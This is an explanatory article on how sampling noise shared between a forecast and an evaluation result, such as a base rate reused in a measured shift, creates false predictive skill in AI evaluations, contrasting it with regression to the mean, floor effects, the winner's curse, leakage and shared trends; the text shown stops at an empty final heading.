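# Spurious predictive skill from sampling noise shared by predictors and evaluation results

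## Evaluation scores, predictors and sampling noise

Spurious predictive skill is a statistical artefact in which a forecast looks accurate but carries no information about the outcome. One source is random error shared by the forecast and the outcome. The problem arises in AI evaluation, where researchers grade a model's answers to a set of questions or tasks. Training runs and agent tests are expensive, so researchers also try to forecast the results before they run the evaluation. If they compute the forecast from some of the same randomly sampled answers that later go into the result, an unlucky sample distorts both, and the match between them can be mistaken for skill. Statisticians encountered the same problem long before language models, in studies of how people change between two measurements.

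### A score is an estimate

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution. Two attempts at the same question can therefore end in different answers, one right and one wrong. A prompt's true rate is the share of successes, or of some behaviour such as refusing, that the model would show over unlimited samples. Researchers can measure only the observed rate, which is the share in the finite set of samples they draw. The random difference between the two rates is sampling noise.

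If the samples are independent and the true rate is p, the number of successes in n samples follows a binomial distribution, and the observed rate has variance

p(1 − p)/n.

If the true rate is 0.3 and ten samples are drawn, the observed rate has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.021 and a standard deviation of √0.021, or about 14.5 percentage points. The most likely outcome, three successes, occurs only 27% of the time. The observed rate is 0.5 or higher in about 15% of draws, and 0.1 or lower in another 15%. With a hundred samples, the standard deviation would be 4.6 points. Halving the noise takes four times as many samples, because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The noise is greatest when the true rate is 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1, where every sample comes out the same.

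Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, reduces sampling noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under study. In one of Miller's examples, a true/false test, the model's rates of correct answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each rate becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance of the rates across questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

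In practice, some randomness remains even at temperature zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents (models that act repeatedly through tools) on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The score for the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run was used, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. The way a server batches requests can by itself change an answer. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, ran an unchanged model on the same open-ended chat prompts in different batches, and 11 to 21% of the replies changed in substance.

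### Noise from answers and noise from questions

A benchmark score is an average over questions, and that brings in a second source of randomness. The questions are themselves a finite pick from the many that could have served. Miller writes the score on question i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i,

where x_i is the expected score on that question (the true rate, if answers are simply right or wrong) and ε_i is the random part that comes from sampling the answer. The variance of a score on a randomly chosen question is then the variance of x across questions plus the average variance of ε.

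Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the two parts separately on many benchmarks, calling the part due to the choice of questions data noise and the part due to resampled answers prediction noise. ("Prediction" here means the model's answer to a question, not a forecast of an evaluation result.) Data noise can mislead even when a model always gives the same answer to a given question. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52. Another 100 questions from the same source could easily reverse the order, since the number correct has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

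With real models, the randomness of the answers (prediction noise) tends to add more noise than the choice of questions (data noise), at least when two models are compared on the same questions. Wang had about 1,000 answers per model and problem on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found prediction noise about twice as large as data noise. The same questions are hard for similar models, so comparing them removes much of the data noise but not the prediction noise.

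Drawing more answers per question reduces only the noise from answers. In another of Miller's examples, the true rates again lie evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is 1/12, and the average sampling variance of a single answer is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the variance of the benchmark score by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the variation between questions.

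When a forecaster predicts the observed rate for each question, randomness in the answers adds noise to the rates being predicted. The choice of questions doesn't change those rates, but it limits how far the forecaster's measured accuracy would apply to other questions. Sampling noise, as defined above, refers only to the randomness of answers.

### What people try to forecast

A predictor is any quantity or model used to forecast an evaluation result, from a simple pass rate to a trained classifier. The target is the result used to score the predictor.

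Some prediction targets are shifts, meaning the score after a change minus the score before it (the baseline). In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which competition mathematics problems a small language model would improve on after post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training. The target was the shift in pass rate on each problem. Duan drew 256 answers per problem from each base model (64 for one batch of problems) and 64 from each of eighteen post-trained models. The candidate predictors included the base model's pass rate, the likelihood it assigned to a correct solution, and the pass rate of a larger model from the same family.

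Other forecasters predict a single number for a whole training run. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) predicts the final performance of a fine-tuned model, one that has had extra training on a particular task. It uses signals of how well the model and the data suit each other, plus short trial stretches of training. It treats the outcome as a random variable because the same configuration can give different results depending on the initialisation and the order of the data. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of a training curve, together with the configuration, a description and code, and had them forecast the rest of the curve. Their benchmark contains 682 real training runs.

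A third task concerns behaviour under a changed prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behaviours in a model and then edits the prompt to see what drives them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

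In the forecasting test built on these experiments, an agent reads the original transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. The agent is not allowed to run the edited prompt. The claim counts as true if the edit moved the observed rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. The test leaves out edits with effects between these thresholds, which removes most borderline cases.

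### How to score a forecast

When the target is a number for each item, the usual measure is a correlation. The Pearson correlation is the covariance of predictor and target divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it is high when a predictor puts the items in the right order, even if the sizes are wrong. Duan uses the Spearman correlation for the gains on mathematics problems.

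When the target is yes or no, as with Karvonen and colleagues' claims, a common score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). The AUC is the probability that the predictor gives a higher value to a randomly chosen item whose answer is yes than to a randomly chosen item whose answer is no, with ties counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

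A forecast can also be useful by improving decisions. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied when a language model should use a tool such as web search. They ran each question with and without the tool, and defined the call's utility as the score with the tool minus the score without it. When the number of calls is limited, a decision rule ranks the questions by predicted utility and uses the tool on the highest-ranked ones. The rule's gain is the sum of the measured utilities for the questions it picked.

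Choosing which questions to search on can matter a great deal. On one set of factual tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 with no search and 0.86 when it always searched. Picking the better option for each question with hindsight would have scored 0.94 and used search on only 39% of the questions. A usable rule can't be counted on to reach 0.94, because it has to choose before either outcome is known.

Zhao and colleagues compare the forecast with a naive one that repeats the last observed value of the curve. Their skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as accurate as the naive forecast, and negative for a worse one.

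All of these measures use observed results, because no others are available. The performance they show is apparent skill. Some or all of it may reflect real knowledge of the target, but the measure alone is not enough to determine how much.

### A running example

Suppose a developer updates a model and wants to know on which prompts a certain behaviour, such as refusing a request, will become more or less common. The developer samples the base model 10 times on each of many prompts, and later samples the updated model 10 times on each of the same prompts.

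| Quantity for one prompt | True | Observed, from 10 samples per model |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (the baseline) | p | p̂ |
| Updated rate | q | q̂ |
| Shift | d = q − p | d̂ = q̂ − p̂ |

The observed shift contains the noise of both sets of samples, so its variance for a given prompt is p(1 − p)/10 + q(1 − q)/10. If the update did not affect a prompt, and its true rate is 0.3 before and after, the observed shift still has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. It will be 20 points or more in one direction or the other about 46% of the time. With a thousand such prompts, the developer would see hundreds of apparently large changes caused only by sampling noise.

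### Reliability and attenuation

How much shared sampling noise matters depends on how large the true differences between items are relative to the noise. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance across items that comes from true differences. It ranges from 0, where the variance is all noise, to 1, where there is no noise.

If the true base rates in the running example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's calculation, their variance is 1/12. The average noise variance with ten samples is 1/60, so the observed base rate has a reliability of about 0.83. If the updated rates have about the same spread and the true shifts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance of the true shifts is 0.01 and the noise variance is about 0.033. The same samples then measure a prompt's shift much less reliably than its base rate, with a reliability of only about 0.23.

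Agent scores can have low reliability even before one is subtracted from another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent five times in each of several hundred configurations on scientific tasks. Among genuine attempts, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and the rest was variation between repeated runs of the same configuration. A single run therefore has a reliability of about 0.46. Averaging five runs divides the noise variance by five, which raises the reliability to about 0.81.

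Reliability depends on the model and the set of items. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran 64 attempts per question on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. On its hardest level, a single attempt had a reliability of 0.304 for GPT-4o with search and 0.629 for GPT-5.

Low reliability in either the predictor or the target normally makes a forecast look worse than it is, because independent noise shrinks the correlation between them towards zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman first described this effect, called attenuation. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast genes, explains why it happens. Unrelated errors in the two measurements cancel on average in the covariance, which is the numerator of the correlation, but they increase the variances in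 the denominator, so the correlation comes out too small.

*A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* describes a test on real data in which researchers lowered the reliability of pairs of psychological tasks by keeping only part of the data. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times, and the average correlation between the tasks tended to fall below its true value.

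Attenuation is a familiar and fairly benign problem, since it leads people to underrate a good predictor. But the argument for it assumes that the errors in the predictor and the target are independent. In the running example, the easiest predictor of the shift to obtain is the base rate p̂, which the developer already has. The target is q̂ − p̂, so both are computed from the same ten base samples and their errors are correlated.

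## How shared noise produces apparent skill

Suppose the update in the running example did nothing, so each prompt's true rate is the same before and after. On a prompt with a true rate of 0.3, the ten base samples might contain five successes by luck. The observed base rate is then 0.5, and because the updated model will score 0.3 on average, the behaviour will seem to have become about 20 percentage points less common. If the base samples had contained only one success, it would seem to have become about 20 points more common. Across many prompts, the developer will find a negative correlation between observed base rate and observed shift, even though none of the true rates changed.

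### The noise covariance

Write the observed predictor as X + e and the observed target as Y + u, where X and Y are the true values and e and u are the noise. The covariance of two sums expands into four terms:

Cov(X + e, Y + u) = Cov(X, Y) + Cov(X, u) + Cov(e, Y) + Cov(e, u).

The two middle terms pair a true value with noise. Sampling noise averages out to zero whatever the true rate is, so both of these terms are zero. (The size of the noise does depend on the true rate, but that doesn't matter here.) What remains is

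observed covariance = Cov(X, Y) + Cov(e, u).

The forecaster cares about Cov(X, Y), which is positive if items with a high true value of the predictor also tend to have a high true value of the target. Cov(e, u) is the noise covariance. It is zero if the predictor and the target come from independent samples, but usually nonzero if they share some samples. It is positive when sampling noise pushes both in the same direction and negative when it pushes them in opposite directions.

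Drawing more samples for each item reduces the noise covariance, which is inversely proportional to the number of shared samples. Adding more items does not reduce it, because the noise covariance is an average over items, not a sum. A developer who uses ten thousand prompts instead of a hundred will estimate the observed covariance more precisely, but the observed covariance will still include the noise covariance.

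### A shared baseline

In the running example, the predictor is p̂ = p + e, where e is the noise in the base samples. The target is the observed shift q̂ − p̂, which equals the true shift d plus the noise f − e, where f is the noise in the updated model's samples. The two sets of samples are independent, so e and f have no covariance, and the noise covariance is

Cov(e, f − e) = −Var(e).

The observed covariance between base rate and shift is therefore Cov(p, d) − Var(e), where Var(e) is the noise variance of the baseline. The noise always lowers the observed covariance.

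Suppose the true rates p have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, and that the update changes none of them. The average of p² is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29, so the average of p(1 − p) is 0.5 − 0.29 = 0.21. Dividing 0.21 by the number of samples per prompt gives the noise variance.

| | 10 samples per model | 100 samples per model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance of the base rate | 0.21/10 = 0.021 | 0.21/100 = 0.0021 |
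| Variance of the observed base rate | 0.04 + 0.021 = 0.061 | 0.04 + 0.0021 = 0.0421 |
| Variance of the observed shift | 2 × 0.021 = 0.042 | 2 × 0.0021 = 0.0042 |
| Covariance of base rate and shift | −0.021 | −0.0021 |
| Correlation | −0.021/√(0.061 × 0.042) = −0.41 | −0.0021/√(0.0421 × 0.0042) = −0.16 |

Taking ten times as many samples shrinks the false correlation by a factor of only about 2.6. Getting it down to −0.05 would take more than a thousand samples per prompt from each model. A significance test doesn't help either, because with a thousand prompts, even a correlation of −0.16 is about five standard errors from zero.

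Taking extra samples only from the updated model strengthens the spurious correlation. If the developer draws 100 samples from the updated model but keeps the original ten from the base model, the noise covariance stays at −0.021 while the variance of the observed shift falls, so the correlation goes from −0.41 to −0.56.

When no prompt has truly changed and both models have the same number of samples, the correlation is

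−√((1 − R)/2),

where R is the reliability of the base rate. It follows that even a fairly reliable baseline causes trouble. A base rate with a reliability of 0.83, the value calculated earlier for ten samples and evenly spread true rates, gives a correlation of −0.29.

At the other extreme, if all prompts have the same true rate, R is zero and the correlation is −1/√2, or −0.71. The correlation is the same at any sample size, because all the variation between prompts is noise, and drawing more samples shrinks the covariance and the variances by the same factor. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, derive the same figure for any two uncorrelated measurements with equal variance.

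When the true change does not depend on the true baseline, the expected slope of observed change on observed baseline is R − 1, where R is the reliability. Fontanari and Santos (2025) use this result in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*. In their blood-pressure example, the reliability is about 0.69, so each extra unit in the first reading goes with a change about 0.31 units lower. With ten samples per model, the running example has a reliability of 0.66 and a slope of −0.34.

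In Fontanari and Santos's model, the slope is still R − 1 when individuals truly change by different amounts, as long as those amounts are unrelated to the starting value. These real changes weaken the correlation, but only slightly. In the running example, if the update changed the true rates by amounts that were unrelated to the base rate and had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the correlation would be −0.38 instead of −0.41.

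A negative correlation is as useful for forecasting as a positive one, because the developer can reverse the predictor and forecast that refusals will increase most on the prompts where they are now rare. This forecast has a correlation of +0.41 with the observed shifts and an AUC of roughly 0.7 for distinguishing apparent rises from apparent falls. Training a predictor will set the sign automatically. The result may also seem plausible, since a behaviour that is already common has little room to increase.

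### When shared noise hides real skill

The noise covariance can also reverse the sign of a true correlation. Suppose the update moves each true rate away from 0.5 by a quarter of its distance, so that 0.7 becomes 0.75 and 0.3 becomes 0.25. The true base rate and the true shift then have a correlation of 1. Their covariance is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, but the noise covariance with ten samples is −0.021, so the observed covariance is −0.011 and the observed correlation is −0.22. The developer would conclude that the behaviour tends to fall where it was common, when it actually rises there.

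If the developer had taken the predictor from a separate set of ten base samples, the correlation would have been +0.20. This has the right sign but is far below 1, because shifts this small are hard to measure with ten samples. The table compares the two cases and adds an update that moves each rate a quarter of the way towards 0.5.

| True relation between base rate and shift | True correlation | Observed, separate base samples | Observed, shared base samples |
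|---|---|---|---|
| Rates move away from 0.5 | +1 | +0.20 | −0.22 |
| No rates move | none (no shifts) | 0 | −0.41 |
| Rates move towards 0.5 | −1 | −0.19 | −0.58 |

Apart from chance variation, independent noise can only weaken (attenuate) a correlation. Shared noise changes the covariance, so it can also create a correlation or reverse its sign. In the last row, shared noise makes the predictor look better than it does with separate samples, but still worse than it is. An observed correlation of −0.41 could therefore come from a useless predictor, and a correlation near zero could come from a good one.

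### How predictors and targets come to share noise

The predictor and target can also share samples when several models are compared with the same reference model. Suppose the developer tests two updates and uses the shifts from one to predict the shifts from the other. If the developer measures both against the same base samples, each observed shift contains −e, so the noise covariance is +Var(e). Even if neither update has any effect, their observed shifts will have a correlation of 0.5 when all three models have equal numbers of samples. With ten samples from the base model and 100 from each updated model, the correlation would be 0.91.

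Duan used one post-trained model's gains on mathematics problems to predict another's. Duan calculated both sets of gains by subtracting the same estimate of the base model's pass rate, so they shared its sampling error. In the main analysis, the correlation between an existing model's gains and a new training run's gains was 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for another. When Duan used separate base samples for the two sets of gains, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28.

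Shared noise does not explain all of that fall, because the separate baselines also used fewer samples, which weakens correlations on its own. For the first base model, the correlation for another predictor, a larger model's pass rate, fell from 0.38 to 0.28 even though that predictor uses no samples from the base model. The existing model's gains remained the best predictor in both cases.

When results are binary, reusing a reference can force agreement. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) counted a problem as solved if at least one of 32 sampled answers passed. An earlier analysis of the same study compared two training runs that differed only in their random seed. It looked at which coding problems had switched between solved and unsolved since the base model, and used the agreement between the runs as evidence that a small training effect was real.

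Fetanat withdrew the argument. If the base model solved a problem and both runs changed its status, both must have failed it, so the direction of the change had to be the same. Some overlap in which problems changed was also to be expected, because noise rarely changes the status of a problem that a model almost always or almost never solves. The earlier analysis had wrongly assumed that chance would spread the changes evenly over all problems.

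A predictor that isn't a pass rate can still share noise with the target. Researchers often compute other features, such as answer length or how often the model gives up, from the same rollouts (complete sampled attempts) that supply the baseline. For one of Duan's base models, many attempts ended without a final answer, and the share of such attempts correlated at 0.26 with the gain from training. An attempt with no final answer can't count as a success, so a batch that happens to have many unfinished attempts tends to lower the base pass rate and inflate the apparent gain. With 256 attempts per problem, as Duan had, this effect adds little to the correlation, but with ten it could add a good deal.

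Runs that look separate can share noise if they use the same random seed, which fixes a program's random choices. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested a robot-control model in a simulator. Three runs on the same simulator seeds gave inconsistent outcomes for 39 to 60% of the seeds, because the model sampled its actions afresh each time. When the researchers also seeded the model's sampling, the outcomes of all 100 episodes matched across three repeats. If a forecaster used one of those repeats for the predictor and another for the baseline, both would contain identical noise.

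Training results also depend on the random seed. If a forecaster measures a predictor early in a run and the target at the end of the same run, both reflect the effect of that run's seed. This is legitimate for predicting how that particular run will turn out, but if the forecaster wants to know what the training recipe does in general, the seed's effect is shared noise, and sampling more answers from the model will not reduce it.

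Differences between runs can be much larger than sampling noise. For two base models, Duan analyzed the variance in a single run's gains on problems the base model rarely solved, and attributed 5% and 7% of it to sampling noise and 28% and 36% to effects common to independent runs. The remaining 57 to 67% was specific to the run, though the runs differed in data and algorithms as well as seeds.

In studies of people, a predictor and an outcome can share noise because both are measured on the same users. Online platforms run A/B tests, which randomly assign customers to two versions of a product and compare the results. The outcome that matters most, such as a customer's long-term value, is often slow and noisy, so platforms look for a proxy, a faster metric on which the effects track those on the outcome. They usually estimate both effects from the same customers. If one group happens to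 contain more keen shoppers, it will look better on both metrics. The noise covariance for one experiment is the covariance of the two metrics across customers in each group, divided by the number of customers in that group, then summed over the two groups.

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, measured the effect of shared noise in an archive of 262 experiments with 69 candidate proxies. Provenzano ranked the proxies on some of the experiments and scored the resulting decisions on others. The standard method, which does not correct for shared noise, earned a reward of 0.249 when each decision and its payoff came from different customers. When both came from the same customers, the reward appeared to be 0.562.

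In online experiments, the noise in two metrics can also be correlated in the opposite direction from the true effects. People who click more may also buy more, so the noise in clicks and purchases has a positive covariance. Clickbait raises clicks but can lower purchases, so the true effects of such changes have a negative covariance, and the two covariances may partly cancel. Provenzano notes that earlier researchers expected this pattern, but that each platform has to check for it in its own experiments.

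### Why cross-validation across items does not help

Researchers often use cross-validation to guard against false skill. They divide the items into groups, fit a predictor on all but one group, test it on the group left out, and repeat until every group has been left out once. This detects a model that has only memorised the details of particular items.

The procedure does not remove shared noise, because the noise arises within each item. Noise in the base samples varies in size and direction from prompt to prompt, but whatever it adds to the observed base rate, it always subtracts from the observed shift. A regression fitted to 500 prompts in the running example would predict a shift 0.34 points lower for each extra point of observed base rate. It would predict equally well on another 500 prompts, accounting for about 17% of the variance in the observed shifts, although the true shift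 was zero for every prompt. A replication with entirely new prompts would also produce this result if the developer again used the same base samples to compute both the base rate and the shift.

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, discuss how shared noise produces apparent skill in rules for deciding when a coding agent should load extra instructions. The same noisy baseline was both an input to the predictor and part of the target. Removing the shared noise requires using different samples for the predictor and the target within each item, because splitting items into training and test groups still leaves each item's baseline noise in both.

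### Earlier discoveries of the problem

Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that two ratios can be spuriously correlated merely because they have the same denominator. In medicine the problem became known as mathematical coupling, which J. P. Archie described in the *Annals of Surgery* in 1981 as a common source of error. Chiolero and colleagues call it common in physiology, where researchers often calculate several quantities from one set of measurements and then test whether they are correlated.

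Mathematical coupling does not require noise. Fontanari and Santos point out that if the values before and after are independent, a baseline correlates negatively with the change from it even when measurements are perfect. In the identity above, that correlation is part of Cov(X, Y), because items that start high really do tend to fall, and a forecaster could legitimately use it. Chiolero and colleagues treat error in the shared measurement as a separate problem, and this error produces the noise covariance.

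In many trials of blood-pressure drugs, blood pressure fell most in the patients whose initial pressure was highest, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more effective in those patients. Chiolero and colleagues report that the association disappeared under more suitable analyses. The false pattern is a form of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones.

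Research on online experiments covered the more general case where the predictor and the target are different metrics and neither is subtracted from the other. According to Provenzano, a 2022 working paper by Cunningham and Kim split the observed covariance between two metrics' effects into a part from true effects and a part from differences between users, which shrinks as the sample grows. That year, analysts at Meta warned that the second part would produce a correlation even if every experiment were an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version of the product.

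Cunningham (2023), in *Experiment Interpretation and Extrapolation*, demonstrated this by simulating 20 A/A tests with a million users, in which the noise in two metrics had a correlation of 0.8. Regressing one metric's measured effect on the other's consistently gave statistically significant slopes of around 0.8, although every true effect was zero. The large number of users made each measured effect tiny but did not change the slope, for the same reason that the correlation of −0.71 between base rate and shift does not depend on sample size.

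## Regression to the mean, leakage and other errors that look alike

Shared noise is one of several reasons a forecast can look better than it is, and the others need different remedies. Researchers can tell most of these causes apart by sampling fresh answers to the same questions and by repeating the analysis on new questions.

### Regression to the mean

Items with extreme scores on a first measurement tend to score closer to average on a second, because the first score probably included some luck in that direction, which does not carry over. In the running example, the mean rate is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.66. Prompts that show the behaviour in eight of the ten base samples are 0.3 above the mean, but only about 66% of that distance is real. Another ten samples from the same model will average 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.3, or about 0.70, on those prompts.

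Regression to the mean requires noise but no predictor. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an unchanged model, Qwen3-8B, the same 60 competition problems twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time. It failed every attempt on 25 problems in the first round, then solved 7 of those 25 in the second, each exactly once. A common rule for detecting new abilities would count all seven as gains from training. Across 110 such comparisons of the model with itself, the rule counted gains on 17.6% of the problems left unsolved in the first round.

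In the running example, a shared baseline makes regression to the mean look like predictive skill, because the prompts observed at 80% will seem to fall by about ten points even if the update did nothing. To check, the developer can draw a second set of base samples for those prompts. If the base model averages 70% on the new samples, as the updated model does, the update didn't change the average for those prompts.

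Regression to the mean can also occur without shared noise. If the target is the updated rate instead of the shift, the predictor and target come from different samples and their noise covariance is zero. Fontanari and Santos point out that regression to the mean then appears as attenuation. In the running example, the slope of updated rate on base rate is 0.66 instead of 1.

That forecast has real skill, because prompts with a high true rate before the update still have a high rate afterwards, but it may contain no information about which prompts will change. Duan found that, for the two base models, signals available before training captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variance in accuracy after training, but only 30% and 24% of the predictable variance in gains.

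### Floors and ceilings

A behaviour that never occurs cannot become rarer. So even without noise, the shift cannot be negative when the true base rate is 0, or positive when it is 1.

*TransHarness* (2026), a paper on improving the software around an agent, gives the exact limits. Let p be the base success rate, r the share of failures that a change turns into successes, and q the share of successes that it turns into failures. The gain is

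(1 − p)r − pq,

which lies between −p and 1 − p. When p is 0.5, the change helps if r is larger than q. When p is 0.9, r must be more than nine times q.

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the gains from a hinting method across 17 pairings of model and benchmark. On average, the four pairings with a base accuracy of at least 85% gained 0.98 percentage points, and the other 13 gained 6.17 points. The high-scoring pairings had fewer errors left to correct, but the method was no worse at correcting them.

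Fresh base samples distinguish a floor effect from regression to the mean. Suppose the true rate is 0 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the rest, and the update raises the rate on the first half to 0.1. Fresh base samples will still predict where the rises occur. If the pattern were only regression to the mean, they would not.

An observed success rate of zero does not show that the true rate is zero. A prompt with a true rate of 0.1 has a 35% chance of producing no successes in ten samples. If the update then lowers its true rate to 0.05, the developer cannot observe the drop, because the measured baseline is already zero, and has a 40% chance of observing a rise in ten new samples.

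Floor effects and regression to the mean can be hard to separate in real data. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, using ten answers per question from each model. Among the questions Llama 3 rarely got right, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 and worse on none. Among those Llama 3 nearly always got right, Llama 3.1 did worse on 105 and better on none. Cacioli attributes this to regression toward the middle, but the explanation relies partly on questions near the floor being able only to go up, which is a floor effect.

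The counting rules also contributed. A change had to exceed 16.7 percentage points to count as reliable, so a question with a base rate of 10% could not count as having fallen. Cacioli also excluded questions that both models always got wrong, so every remaining question with a base rate of zero had risen. A second set of answers from Llama 3 would show how much of the pattern was regression to the mean.

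### The winner's curse

When people choose the highest of several noisy scores, that score is on average too high, an effect called the winner's curse. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a constructed example with 50 classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 86%. If each has an independent test score based on 200 cases, the best score will average 91.2%.

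Leaderboards have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified and estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The leaderboard's top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

The winner's curse resembles shared noise because developers use the same data to pick the winner and to score it. But the winner's curse requires a choice among candidates. If a developer settles on a single predictor before seeing any data, the winner's curse cannot explain the predictor's apparent skill, though shared noise still can.

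Both errors occur in systems that improve themselves. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions, score several candidates on a small set of questions, and keep the best one if it beats the current version. If the measured gains of the candidates have standard deviation σ, and a share R of their variance reflects true differences, the best candidate's gain is overstated on average by

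(1 − R) σ κ,

where κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise that differs between candidates has one of 4, then σ is about 4.5 and R is 0.2. The best of four candidates will look about 3.7 points better than it is.

The formula assumes that each decision uses new questions, but most such systems reuse the same ones. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 questions used for selection than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

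These systems also measure every candidate's gain against the same baseline, the current instruction's score. If the current instruction won by luck, every later candidate looks worse by comparison. Hu and Tang suggest that this could make a system keep a lucky instruction and reject real improvements. With 16 questions, gains over a previously selected instruction were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that their model implied for fresh questions. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since later candidates may share some of the current instruction's luck.

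### Screening predictors before validation

Selection can also happen before the official test of a predictor. Suppose a developer has 100 prompts and 1,000 features that are unrelated to the shift. The feature that correlates best with the observed shift will have a correlation of about 0.34, positive or negative. If the developer then cross-validates a regression on that feature, the regression will still appear to predict the shift, because the prompts in every test group helped to select the feature. DelSole and Shukla demonstrated this false skill with random predictors in 2009.

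In another of Baygin and colleagues' constructed examples, a classifier chooses among 10,000 random features to sort 60 cases into two classes. Choosing the features before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%. Repeating the choice within each training set, without the test cases, gives 51.7%, about chance.

*Artificial skill in monsoon onset prediction* (2019) describes the same bias in weather research, where forecasters tuned and verified a model on overlapping data. The paper notes that the setting with the highest measured skill may still be the right one to use, but it is a mistake to take that measurement at face value.

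Testing a screened predictor on new prompts shows whether it was chosen by luck, because a lucky feature will not correlate with the shifts on those prompts, but this test does not detect shared noise. Resampling answers to the original 100 prompts is not enough to detect a lucky choice. If the true shifts vary, a useless feature may match them by chance on those prompts, and it will still match them after the answers are resampled.

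### Is shared noise a kind of leakage?

In machine learning, leakage means a model has access to information about the target that it should not have. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. In one of their examples, researchers predicted whether patients had hypertension partly from whether they took drugs for hypertension. A doctor assessing a new patient would not have that information.

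Whether shared noise counts as leakage depends on the definition. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between predictor and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Shared noise fits this definition well. The correlation of −0.41 in the running example exists only because the developer used the same ten samples twice.

The shared-noise error fits less well with *Leakage in data mining* (2012), which defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not be legitimately available. The developer has the base rate before any update, so nothing has leaked from the future. The noise in the base rate predicts only the error in the measured shift and contains no information about the true shift. Someone betting on the measured shift from that same baseline could use the base rate to win money.

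The broader definition is more useful here because developers often check for leakage by asking whether each feature will exist at the time of use, and a base rate with shared noise passes that check. The remedy also differs, since the developer should drop a feature that will not be available, but can keep the base rate as a predictor and measure the baseline for the shift from separate samples.

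### Shared trends

Two series that both rise over time will be correlated even if their fluctuations are unrelated. Suppose the scores on two benchmarks each rise by one point per model release, with independent fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 3 points. Over ten releases, the correlation will be about 0.48. Over twenty, it will be about 0.79, because the trend accounts for more of the variation over a longer period. One score appears to forecast the other, but it doesn't help predict whether the next release will score above or below the trend.

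In *Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions*, Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson (2013) found that retrospective predictions of global temperature had a higher correlation with observations over two periods combined than in either one. The correlation was 0.43 for 1962–1981, 0.75 for 1982–2002 and 0.76 for both together. Even an unskilful prediction tends to resemble the conditions it started from, and the warming trend links those conditions to later temperatures. The mean squared error for the combined period cannot be lower than in both parts, because it is a weighted average of their errors.

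The shared element here is a real, steady trend rather than sampling noise, so drawing more samples makes the problem worse. In the benchmark example, if the fluctuations around the trend came from sampling, more samples would shrink them and bring the correlation closer to 1. Correlating the changes from one release to the next removes the trend, and the expected correlation falls to zero.

### Three hard cases

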